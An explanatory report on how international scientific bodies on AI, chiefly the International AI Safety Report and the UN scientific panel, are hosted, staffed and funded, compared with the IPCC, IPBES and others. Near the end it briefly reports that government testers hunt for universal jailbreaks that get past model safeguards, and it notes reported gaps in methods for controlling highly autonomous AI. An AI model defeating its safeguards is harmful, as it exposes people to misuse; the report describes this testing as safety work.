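# Hosting and funding an international scientific body on AI

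## What are the international scientific bodies on AI, and why do they need a home?

International scientific bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) review what researchers know about the technology and report it to governments. The two most important are the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The British government commissioned the Safety Report in 2023, and staff of a British government institute still do much of its administration. The United Nations General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 experts in February 2026. A network of national AI safety institutes also tests AI systems. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel has a settled long-term home or budget, although governments expect both to report every year.

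### What a scientific assessment is

In a scientific assessment, experts review existing research to inform governments, without running new experiments or setting rules. The UN Panel's first publication, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), is a fair example. The members wrote, for instance, that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. They took that figure from one study and considered it alongside research on jobs, health care, child safety and many other topics, citing 386 references in all.

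These bodies assess the science but do not regulate AI. A regulator can fine a company or keep a product off the market, whereas a government can ignore an assessment it dislikes. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the panel's analysis as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can therefore report, as they did in July 2026, that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, while leaving governments to decide how to respond. The Safety Report follows the same rule. When the UK Government announced the project in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), it promised a summary of existing research with no policy or regulatory recommendations.

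Testing AI models, unlike assessing the research on them, produces new evidence. The UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI systems. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung reported that it evaluated 16 models in its first twelve months. Its staff put hundreds of automated questions to a model and bring in specialists to probe it with threat scenarios. They also run trials in which novices attempt potentially harmful tasks with AI, to measure how much it helps them. The institute withholds some results because they are sensitive, so a panel that works only from published papers never sees them.

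Governments want assessments because most of them cannot judge the technology alone. The UN Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to examine the most capable models. The need to decide when to act makes this harder, a problem that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an "evidence dilemma" in the latest Safety Report. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed. An assessment cannot remove this dilemma, but it can give governments a shared account of the evidence to argue from.

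### The three bodies

The Safety Report published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it and has final responsibility for the text. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an Expert Advisory Panel that gives technical feedback on drafts. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the staff. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to complement the UN Panel's work.

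The UN Panel covers AI's opportunities and social effects as well as its risks, but only outside the military domain. Its members, whom the UN picked from more than 2,600 applicants, serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They produce a report every year and present it at the UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the staff. Bengio chairs this body too, jointly with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

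The group of safety institutes known as the Network began in 2024 with ten members and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Each member is a government body that answers to its own state. The institutes compare ways of measuring AI risks, and the British and American ones had run several joint tests before the Network first met. Their main contribution to an international assessment would be test results and the skill to interpret them.

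### From the 2018 plan to the UN Panel

- June 2018: Canada and France called for an international study group on AI, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In December they announced a mandate for an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence".
- November 2023: At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support what became the Safety Report. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it.
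- May 2024: Bengio's team published an interim version in the same month as the second summit, in Seoul.
- September 2024: A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI. UN member states committed themselves to creating one in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.
- August 2025: The General Assembly established the UN Panel by resolution, after negotiations that Costa Rica and Spain led and that The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls "arduous".
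- February 2026: The General Assembly appointed the 40 members.
- July 2026: The UN Panel released its preliminary report and presented it in Geneva. Its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

Canada and France had wanted something close to what the UN later built. The mandate for their 2018 plan, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, provided for "reports and assessments, at the request of its members". The United States at first objected because it feared that too much attention to regulation would hamper American innovation, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*. In June 2020, 15 founding members, including the United States, launched the Global Partnership on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed to house the partnership's staff. This gave the 2018 plan a home,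 but its purpose had shifted by then, and the partnership's experts would conduct research and pilot projects (OECD, 2020).

The UN's plan came from its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that began work in October 2023. The first recommendation in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, was to create an independent scientific panel. The advisers found that seven countries had joined all seven of the prominent AI initiatives they examined outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, while 118 had joined none. They also worried that there was so much information about AI that it was hard to tell hype from reality, and that this confusion favoured the major AI companies over policymakers and the public.

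The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a panel of 30 to 50 experts, serving voluntarily for an initial three to five years. They would write an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. A UN team would support them, with staff from a new AI office and from agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The advisers cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the UN's committee on atomic radiation as precedents, but advised against copying any existing body directly. Member states adopted much of this. The UN Panel's size and its members' terms fall within the proposed ranges, and ITU and UNESCO both supply staff.

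### Who does what: one imaginary report

Suppose thirty governments commission a report on how much AI systems can help a novice attack a power grid. Their decision to commission it is the report's mandate, which determines the question, the deadline, and whether there will be a second edition.

Thirty governments that set up a scientific body together have no shared office or bank account, so they need a host government or organisation to give the body its legal status, offices and staff contracts. The British state does this for the Safety Report, so the 2026 edition is Crown property.

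The body also needs funding. If the UN is the host, the steadiest source is its regular budget, the part of UN spending that all member states must cover according to a fixed scale. Otherwise the body depends on voluntary contributions, which are money or staff that donors choose to give. Donors can earmark a contribution, which means restricting it to a specific use, such as flying in experts from poorer countries. Several donors can also pay into a trust fund, an account that finances the body under agreed rules.

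The governments appoint a chair, or the experts elect one from among themselves. The chair leads the experts, settles their disputes and is responsible for the text. A dozen writers read the research on cyberattacks and produce a draft, mostly alongside other jobs. Everything else falls to the secretariat, the staff who organise a body's meetings, drafting, reviews, money and publication. They send the draft to reviewers in thirty capitals, sort several hundred comments, chase late chapters and pay the translators. Sorting and condensing comments for busy writers also gives the staff some say in which ones count. The workload is heavy. The real UN Panel held a three-day plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings in the three months before its preliminary report.

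At the end of the year, the secretariat publishes the report and the chair presents it to the governments. By then companies have replaced the AI systems that the writers studied, and the governments want an update, which takes the same people and money again.

### Why the home matters

A standing body needs staff, money and a mandate that outlast the government or summit that created it, whereas a single report can rely on goodwill. The British government that commissioned the Safety Report lost office in July 2024, and the report continued because the next government chose to support it. Countries' support at summits is no more stable. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted that Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministerial statement at Seoul six months later.

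The UN will outlast any summit, but that does not guarantee the panel's funding. In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without them. António Guterres, the Secretary-General who convened the advisory body and recommended the 40 members, leaves office at the end of December 2026, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports. His successor may not share his interest in AI.

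Whoever provides the staff and money could also influence the findings. A host can choose who works in the secretariat. A donor can earmark funds for the topics it prefers, or stop giving after an unwelcome chapter. Private money raises a further concern. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the UN Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that UN agencies compete for a shrinking pot of donor money and lobby governments to enlarge their mandates. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that governments wanted to confine the UN to administrative and logistical support for this reason. The chance to influence findings doesn't prove that anyone has done so, but readers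 who distrust the host or the donors may discount the findings anyway.

### Five tests for a host and a budget

Five criteria help to compare the possible arrangements: independence, legitimacy, speed, secure funding and access to technical evidence. No arrangement is likely to do well on all five, because some of the criteria conflict.

Independence means that no host, donor, government or company can alter the experts' choice of evidence or their conclusions. Legitimacy means that governments, including those with no AI industry and no seat at the early summits, accept that the body addresses their concerns. According to Oweke, the central difficulty is that heavy government involvement can damage scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make the findings irrelevant to them. Diplomats fought over this when they negotiated the UN Panel. Developing countries wanted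 governments to give it some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

Scientific assessments of AI need to be published before their findings go out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By Oweke's count, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, largely because of the reviews that make its reports hard to dismiss. Experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford institute in July 2024 concluded, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. They suggested dividing the work between periodic UN reports,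 with deep involvement from member states, and narrower annual assessments of advanced AI, written by a separate body.

Funding is secure if the body can hire people for several years without asking donors for money each time, and if no single donor can force it to close by withdrawing. A large gift that lasts only a short time does not make funding secure, even if the donor attaches no conditions.

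Access to technical evidence means the experts' ability to see more than published research. The UN Panel reported that leading developers had begun to restrict deployment of models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds, and outside scientists can hardly study a model they cannot use. A government with a testing institute may already have examined such a model, which favours a national host on this criterion. However, that government may be unwilling to share sensitive results with an international panel, and other countries may be unwilling to accept those results on trust.

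## How have older scientific bodies been hosted and paid for?

Most of the scientific panels that governments have set up since the 1950s work from borrowed offices and rely on voluntary contributions. One of the oldest, a committee the UN General Assembly created in 1955 to review research on atomic radiation, is instead paid for by the UN's regular budget. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) says the committee has kept its scientific authority for nearly seventy years on this stable funding, but can be slow to respond to new issues. Only 31 states take part in it. The later climate and biodiversity panels admitted far more governments, but they have to ask donors for money every year.

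### The climate panel's offices and staff

People most often compare the UN Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC dates from 1988 and has 195 member governments and two parent organizations, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Its secretariat is at WMO's address in Geneva. WMO pays the salary of the secretary, who runs the office, and UNEP pays the deputy's. A trust fund covers the other posts, and the IPCC (2025) budgeted 2.5 million Swiss francs (CHF) for them for 2026. A franc is worth a little more than a US dollar.

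WMO, the host, also charges the IPCC for services. It used to provide more of its administrative help free, but the 2026 budget moved CHF 300,000 of that cost to the trust fund. This doubled the IPCC's bill from WMO for administration, computing and utilities to CHF 600,000.

The secretariat organises the assessments, and scientists write them. The scientists volunteer hundreds of hours, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. They belong to three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Small staffs called technical support units each help one group. Governments host these units and pay for most of their work. China and France host the units for the first group, the Netherlands and Singapore host those for the second, and the 2025 budget paper listed Malaysia and the United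 States as hosts for the third.

Much of the IPCC's cost does not appear in its budget. In 2024 Japan paid CHF 990,930, about four times its contribution to the general trust fund, for a unit that helps develop methods for counting national emissions. A unit in a poorer country may need outside funding. Malaysia's received about CHF 900,000 in earmarked money from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States.

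The IPCC's Bureau of elected scientists steers the panel's work between meetings of the full membership. The Bureau met for two days in Geneva in February 2026 to go over the panel's rules of procedure. The *Report by the Secretariat* (2026) lists 62 participants, including government representatives, and the trust fund paid for 18 of them to travel.

Member governments give final approval to each Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read, by going through it line by line until they reach consensus. Velasco and colleagues argue that this secures political support from all the governments involved, and note that the assessments became the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement. A minister can hardly dismiss a finding that the ministry's own delegates accepted. However, the procedure is slow, and it lets governments bargain over a scientific text, so they may soften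 a finding or change what the summary emphasises.

### What the climate panel costs and who pays

The secretariat presented a proposed 2026 budget of CHF 12.06 million at a session in Lima in October 2025. The largest item was CHF 4.8 million for meetings of authors and experts, followed by CHF 3.2 million for the secretariat. Another CHF 2 million was for sessions of the governing bodies, and the remaining CHF 2 million was for translation, editing, outreach and similar work. Only 89 of the 195 member countries sent representatives to the session, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a service that reports on environmental talks.

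Adding up the same figures differently shows how much the IPCC spends on legitimacy, in the sense of poorer countries taking part. About CHF 5.5 million, close to half the total, pays for delegates and authors from developing countries and former communist economies to attend meetings. The IPCC allows CHF 4,000 for each journey. A four-day session of all the governments costs CHF 760,000, of which CHF 480,000 brings in 120 delegates who might otherwise stay at home.

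In 2025 the IPCC spent CHF 6.9 million, well below its revised budget of CHF 10.4 million. Contributions came to CHF 3.8 million, and the panel covered the difference from its reserves, which fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million (IPCC, 2026).

The United States has been by far the largest donor, giving CHF 53.4 million between 1989 and mid-2025, or 30 percent of all contributions to the general fund. The European Union, the secretariat of the UN climate convention, Germany and France come next, with CHF 11 to 13 million each. Private foundations have given only about CHF 100,000 in 36 years, whereas a private donor helped pay for the UN Panel's first report.

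### The United States stops paying, twice

The United States stopped contributing to the IPCC in 2017, during Donald Trump's first year as president, and again in 2025, at the start of his second term. The table's figures come from the IPCC's accounts and are in millions of Swiss francs. The IPCC records some multi-year pledges in the year the donor makes them, which explains the peak in 2018.

| Year | United States | European Union | All donors |
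|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.96 | 0.14 | 4.38 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0.29 | 4.62 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 13.77 |
| 2019 | 0.38 | 1.19 | 5.40 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 4.14 |
| 2021 | 1.31 | 0.70 | 6.65 |
| 2022 | 1.40 | 1.82 | 7.99 |
| 2023 | 1.35 | 3.15 | 8.81 |
| 2024 | 1.45 | 0.04 | 5.29 |
| 2025 | 0 (to June) | 0 (to June) | 3.8 |

Total contributions rose in 2017 despite the first loss of American funding, which had made up 45 percent of the money in 2016. Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom together gave or promised CHF 1.4 million more than the year before. In 2018 France promised a further CHF 4.7 million, which it paid in four yearly instalments. American payments resumed at a low level in 2018 and recovered to about CHF 1.3 million by 2021.

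The second time, other donors did not make up for the missing American payment, and contributions fell by almost exactly that amount, about CHF 1.5 million, between 2024 and 2025. Irregular payments from a friendly donor can disrupt a budget as much as a hostile donor's withdrawal. Total contributions had fallen further between 2023 and 2024, by CHF 3.5 million, while the United States was still paying, mostly because the European Union's recorded contribution went from CHF 3.15 million to almost nothing.

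The formal American exit followed on 7 January 2026, when Trump directed the government in a memorandum to withdraw from 66 organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the IPCC and the biodiversity panel as non-UN bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) confirms that agencies must stop participating in and funding these bodies, though American funding for the IPCC had already ended.

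The IPCC could lose more than the direct US contribution because of the withdrawal. The United States was also one of four countries that helped run the panel's data centre, and it is leaving the UN climate convention too. The convention's secretariat gave the IPCC about CHF 232,000 in the first half of 2025, nearly as much as Norway did, and may find such payments harder to make without American support.

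In March 2026 the secretariat calculated that if donors kept giving CHF 3.8 million a year and spending followed the plan, the reserves would run out by the end of 2028, before the current set of reports was complete. Finishing the reports on the normal plan would require CHF 5.8 million a year, about 50% more, and would leave only CHF 5 million to close the organisation down in an orderly way.

Severe cuts would save the fund but damage the work. The secretariat considered holding every meeting online from 2027 and dropping all translation of the new reports, which would cut spending that year from CHF 9.8 million to CHF 3.1 million. Holding meetings online could keep some countries from taking part. Before an online meeting in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026)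 that fewer than ten had managed to take part.

### Money that the secretariat may not spend

The IPCC came closest to stopping in late 2026. The immediate cause was a disagreement among governments over when the three working groups would publish their next reports. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three by 2028, when governments will take stock of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted. They argued that scientific rigour and wider participation required more time, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026).

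The dispute spread to the budget, because a schedule determines how many meetings the panel must pay for and when. Some governments objected to spending proposals that seemed to favour one timetable. In October 2026 a week of talks in Addis Ababa ended without a budget and, for the sixth time in nearly three years, without a schedule. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting reported a "serious funding crisis". Contributions were also late. Around mid-year an IPCC speaker had told climate negotiators in Bonn that only 19 percent of the approved 2026 budget had arrived, according to the Pacific news service PINA.

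The fund still had money, but the secretariat cannot spend it without an approved budget, so even a full reserve would not have helped. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and IPCC author, explained that this rule covers everyday office work as well as meetings. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said in the spring that the finances caused no "existential angst", but by December he was calling the situation existential.

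Governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 in early December, less than a month before the old one ran out. Skea called the new budget a "severe compromise". Robert Vautard, co-chair of the working group on physical science, told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's announcement was optimistic, even "misleading" (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). He accepted that work could continue, but under very difficult conditions. The dispute over dates was deferred to the next session, in Singapore in March 2027.

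Consensus gives every government this power over the budget, whatever it pays. China, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have together given about CHF 630,000 to the general fund since 1989, less than 0.5% of the total, and India does not appear among the donors. Cash is a poor measure of what a country contributes, since China also hosts a support unit and hosted a full session in 2025. A rule that gave poor countries less say because they are poor would also be hard to defend. Still, an organisation that needs everyone's consent to spend money can fail in many more ways than one that only needs donors.

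### The biodiversity panel

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does a similar job for nature. Ninety-four governments founded it in Panama City in 2012. Germany hosts its secretariat in Bonn and contributes to the cost. Nature4Climate's *IPBES12* explains that IPBES is not a UN body. It relies for legal standing on UNEP, a UN body that acts as its secretariat. Even a week of meetings needs a party that can legally sign for it, so when the British government agreed to host the platform's annual session in Manchester in February 2026, it signed a treaty with the UN, represented by UNEP (*Agreement between the United Nations … and the Government of the United Kingdom*, 2026).

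IPBES splits the management of its work between its Bureau and a 25-member Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the science. Governments elect the panel for three-year terms. They also negotiate the summaries, as at the IPCC, and in Manchester they worked through the main messages of a report on business and biodiversity. IPBES counts Indigenous and local knowledge as evidence alongside published research, which Velasco and colleagues think makes the assessments more complicated to write.

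The main difference from the IPCC is the timetable, because IPBES plans separate assessments, each with its own date. One on monitoring biodiversity was due in 2026, another on planning the use of land and sea is due in 2027, and a second global assessment should follow in 2028 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). A delay to one report need not hold up the others, and the platform can choose a narrow topic without waiting for the next full cycle of reports. In Manchester, the budget group negotiated the budgets for 2026 and 2027 together, with a provisional one for 2028. This matters because the members will not meet again until the second half of 2027, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026).

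IPBES also depends on a trust fund, and it lost a founding member when the United States decided to leave. IPBES called the news "deeply disappointing" and praised American scientists as some of its most engaged contributors, in a statement republished in Maine Environmental News' *United States’ Announced Intention to Withdraw from Participation in IPBES* (2026). In Manchester, its chair, David Obura, asked governments to help close the gap in the fund. France, Japan and the United Kingdom announced pledges, and two new members, Malta and Cyprus, had already promised money. These promises came quickly, but it is too early to tell whether they will last.

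An established secretariat can begin work on a new subject while a new body is still arguing over its rules. Governments created a science panel on chemicals, waste and pollution in 2025. It met at the same time as IPBES in February 2026, but its meeting went less well, and it still lacked basic institutional arrangements. IISD's *IPBES Launches Business and Biodiversity Assessment* relayed an observation that IPBES might produce a report on pollution faster than the pollution panel could. (IISD is a Canadian research institute that publishes the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*.)

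### Why the Global Partnership on AI did not become a scientific panel

The Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the Canadian and French plan of 2018, had a host from the start. The founders' draft, in the French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, provided for working groups, a secretariat, a yearly meeting of ministers or other senior officials, and a yearly plenary of experts to produce a report. Participating countries would commit to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions.

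The partnership kept part of this structure: its secretariat was at the OECD, and government-funded centres in Montreal and Paris supported its experts. But the experts turned to research and pilot projects, and in 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI. It never published a regular assessment that governments accepted as a shared account of the science.

The early American objections are part of the explanation, but the draft also had weaknesses. Under the draft, the panel would "showcase key achievements in AI" as well as report on problems, and a body that promotes a technology is badly placed to assess it. A steering committee with seats for states, industry, scientists and civil groups would have overseen the work. Members also had to accept a declaration of shared values, which would probably have kept some governments out even if they found the science useful.

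Funding probably reinforced the change of purpose. A government that pays for an expert centre in its own city can show a finished project for its money, whereas an assessment belongs to everybody and may contain bad news for the government that paid for it. The draft named no donor for the yearly report and gave the secretariat only administrative duties, so nobody's job depended on producing the report.

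In November 2023, governments at Bletchley backed the new Safety Report even though the partnership already had a secretariat, member states and a network of experts. This was the clearest sign of the partnership's limits. It had offices and a host, but it lacked a clear mandate to write an assessment and people whose main job was to finish it.

### A panel housed by a foundation

A scientific panel can also operate without governments. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP) is a group of academics that reviews research on how societies might improve. Its executive secretariat is in Paris, where an independent French scientific foundation provides the offices, according to IPSP's *Secretariat*. One director leads a few collaborators, with help from interns. The panel began a second round of work in 2024 from Paris and Dhaka.

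This arrangement avoids some of the trouble that nearly stopped the IPCC. Governments cannot withhold the budget because they dislike a timetable, or send delegations to rewrite the summary. A foundation can hire staff and open a bank account under ordinary national law, without a treaty. The panel could also change hosts more easily than a body that needs the agreement of 195 states.

On the other hand, the secretariat must raise its own money as well as run the research, events, website and accounts, and time that a small office spends on funding applications is time it can't spend checking chapters. No government has committed to reading the result either, so the panel has to persuade people to read it. Choosing donors would be even harder for an AI panel, because many large private fortunes come from technology companies or are invested in them. A foundation could protect the panel from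 ministries but leave it more exposed to the industry it assesses.

### What carries over to AI

The IPCC's accounts suggest that promises of funding over several years, like the French one of 2018, are more useful than larger gifts that arrive unpredictably. In Lima, Skea asked for predictable, multi-year funding, according to a draft record from the IPCC (2026). Reserves also help. The IPCC entered 2026 with enough to cover about two years of spending at the 2025 rate, which gives it time to look for new donors. A new AI body would have no reserves unless a donor provided them at the start.

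An AI body could also face a budget crisis like the one in 2026. A simple precaution would be to let the old budget continue automatically until governments agree on a new one. Governments might still disagree about what a report should cover or when it should appear, but the office would stay open while they resolved it.

An AI panel without a full session of governments would probably spend less on travel than the IPCC. At the IPCC's rate of CHF 4,000 a journey, bringing all 40 members of the UN Panel to one meeting would cost CHF 160,000. That is a third of what the IPCC budgets just to fly delegates from poorer countries to one of its sessions. The AI panel could therefore spend more of its money on research staff. However, a government that took no part in the drafting has less reason to stand by the text.

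The IPCC's slow pace is the feature least suited to a body on AI. Its members have failed for nearly three years to agree on when to publish, and in that time an interim version and two full editions of the Safety Report have come out. A long cycle is workable in climate science because the main findings change slowly, but findings about AI soon go out of date. The IPBES practice of giving each assessment its own date is more promising, especially if the reports are short. Velasco and colleagues also conclude that AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels have managed.

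Relying on unpaid authors is a related problem. A climate scientist may give up hundreds of hours for a report that comes every six or seven years, while a university pays their salary. An annual AI report would require that effort every year. Some of the people who know most about the newest systems work for the companies that build them, which pay far more than universities and may not let them speak freely. An AI panel will probably need more paid writers than the IPCC has, or a larger pool of volunteers who take turns.

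Access to evidence is a harder problem. IPCC authors rely heavily on published research, and governments help to run the data centre that serves them. A few companies hold much of the comparable evidence about AI, such as internal test results and records of how people misuse a product. A secure budget and the approval of 195 governments would not give a panel the right to see it.

Giving companies a role in the body, as the founders of the 2018 plan did with industry seats on the steering committee, might improve access to company data. But it would also let companies help direct an assessment of their own products. Velasco and colleagues recommend including private-sector knowledge in ways that protect a panel's integrity and avoid conflicts of interest. The IPCC set aside CHF 15,000 for advice on such conflicts in 2025. A panel that relied on company data would have to spend much more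 to check both its experts' interests and the data.

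## How does the UK government run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report?

Nine of the Safety Report's 14 secretariat staff work in the UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The other five work at Mila in Montreal, where the chair, Yoshua Bengio, also has a post. The report has avoided the kind of budget dispute that nearly stopped the IPCC, mainly because one government provides most of its secretariat and the others have no vote on its text.

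### From the commission to the finished text

Three months after Britain commissioned the report, the UK government set out the working rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The rules give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording.

Officials wrote these rules for the first report and intended to update them before any later report. The UK government's web page for the rules records only one change since 2024, a new list of panel members in July 2025. But the process that Bengio and colleagues describe in the 2026 edition matches the old rules on the main points, so the two together give a fair picture of how the work is done.

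Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann advised Bengio during this phase and became consultants to the team in July. The secretariat then handled the administrative work of recruiting writers. Under the rules, it also advises on whom to choose, but the chair appoints them.

Thirty-three people wrote the text. Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, led the writing, with three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 others under them. Most work at universities, think tanks or research groups, and none lists a developer of leading AI models as an employer. One works for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the British government funds. The credits list the writers' affiliations but not who paid them for this work.

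Outside specialists read the early drafts. The secretariat then organised a review of the combined draft by the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Eighteen companies took part, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as did about 30 civil society organisations. Five of those organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, also had someone among the writers. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it makes the review a little less external than the list suggests.

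| Group | People | Who picks them | Say over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | UK government | Final decision |
| Writers | 33 | Chair | Write the drafts and decide which comments to use, under the chair |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Chair | Advice |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Comments, with a right to record dissent |
| Secretariat | 14 | UK institute (9) and Mila (5) | Collects comments and coordinates edits |

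Each of the 29 countries and three organisations nominated one panel member, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). Many nominees are scientists. The UK government's list of members shows that Canada chose its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and Brazil chose a professor from the University of São Paulo's institute of mathematics and computer science. Australia's nominee directs research at a branch of the national science agency, according to the Australian government. Nominees are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries after publication.

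The rules require the panel to meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair. The secretariat collects the members' comments and coordinates the resulting changes. If members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for wording that everyone can accept. If they can't find it, the chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version. Members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

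If one country's nominee thinks a paragraph on cyberattacks overstates the danger, they can argue the point at both meetings and ask for a footnote, but they cannot remove the paragraph or delay publication. At the IPCC, a government with the same objection could hold up the Summary for Policymakers until the wording changed.

The Crown owns the finished report, but the government publishes it under an open licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the source. A new host could therefore build on the earlier editions without asking the government for permission.

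The team has published an interim report and two full editions, each timed for a summit, as well as two short supplements called "key updates", in October and November 2025. The first update covered new AI capabilities and what they imply for risk. The government also put summaries of the 2025 edition online in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the UN's official languages other than English.

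### Who does what in London and Montreal

Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat is responsible for every administrative task and for delivering the report on time and to a high standard. It forms the Expert Advisory Panel by approaching governments, calls the meetings and sorts the comments. It also advises the chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. This duty brings British officials closest to the content, because advice that ministers will not understand a passage, or will misread it, can change what the passage says even if no one intends to interfere.

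The rules refer to a single secretariat and do not divide the work between London and Montreal, but the arrangement seems stable on both sides. The credits of the November 2025 update, part of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), list eight people at the British institute and the same five at Mila who appear in the 2026 edition. Enquiries go to a DSIT address.

Bengio's team in Montreal seems to handle the chair's communications and some of the policy thinking, while the British institute in London runs the process. The press release for the 2026 edition came from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, which described the institute's role as "operational support". Two of the Mila staff, Benjamin Prud'homme and Jonathan Barry, have also written with Bengio about the future of the AI summits.

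The division partly protects the report's independence. Bengio, who has the final word, does not work for the host government, and neither do five of the people who help him. If British officials pressed for changes to the text, he could object publicly with help from his own staff. The protection would be weaker if the chair relied on DSIT for all the staff.

### What Britain pays

DSIT's research plans allocate £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Those four years total the £240 million that the government announced for the institute in 2025, as reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The plans list the institute's budget as a single line, so they do not show the cost of the Safety Report separately.

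If each of the nine London staff cost £100,000 a year, including overheads, they would cost £900,000 in total, which is 1.5% of the institute's annual £60 million and far less than the IPCC's secretariat costs. This rough estimate leaves out the Montreal staff, translation, travel and any payments to writers, so the whole report must cost more, perhaps several times as much.

Even so, the report is probably cheap for a government that already runs a large testing institute, which makes it easy to keep. It would also be easy to cut, because a minister could end it without changing a visible budget line. The institute's allocation stays flat until 2030, so inflation will reduce what it can buy, and the secretariat will have to compete with the testing teams for money. Britain must also hold a general election by August 2029, before the spending plan ends.

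### What the arrangement does well

Speed is the clearest advantage. The interim report appeared six months after the Bletchley summit, and the team has produced five publications in 21 months. The team does miss deadlines, though the first full report was only a few weeks late. It was due in the last quarter of 2024 under that year's rules and came out on 29 January 2025.

The key updates let the writers report a change in AI capabilities within months, without revising every chapter, and they need much less review than a full edition.

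The host also has technical staff that few countries can match. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. It also has access agreements with the major developers. The testers are separate from the secretariat, but they work in the same organisation, and their results reach the report's writers.

Clare argued in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI safeguards had improved a good deal, though skilled attackers could still defeat them. The discussion is transcribed in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). The institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Clare said the testers could find one in minutes at the start of 2025, but took seven to ten hours with the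 newest models.

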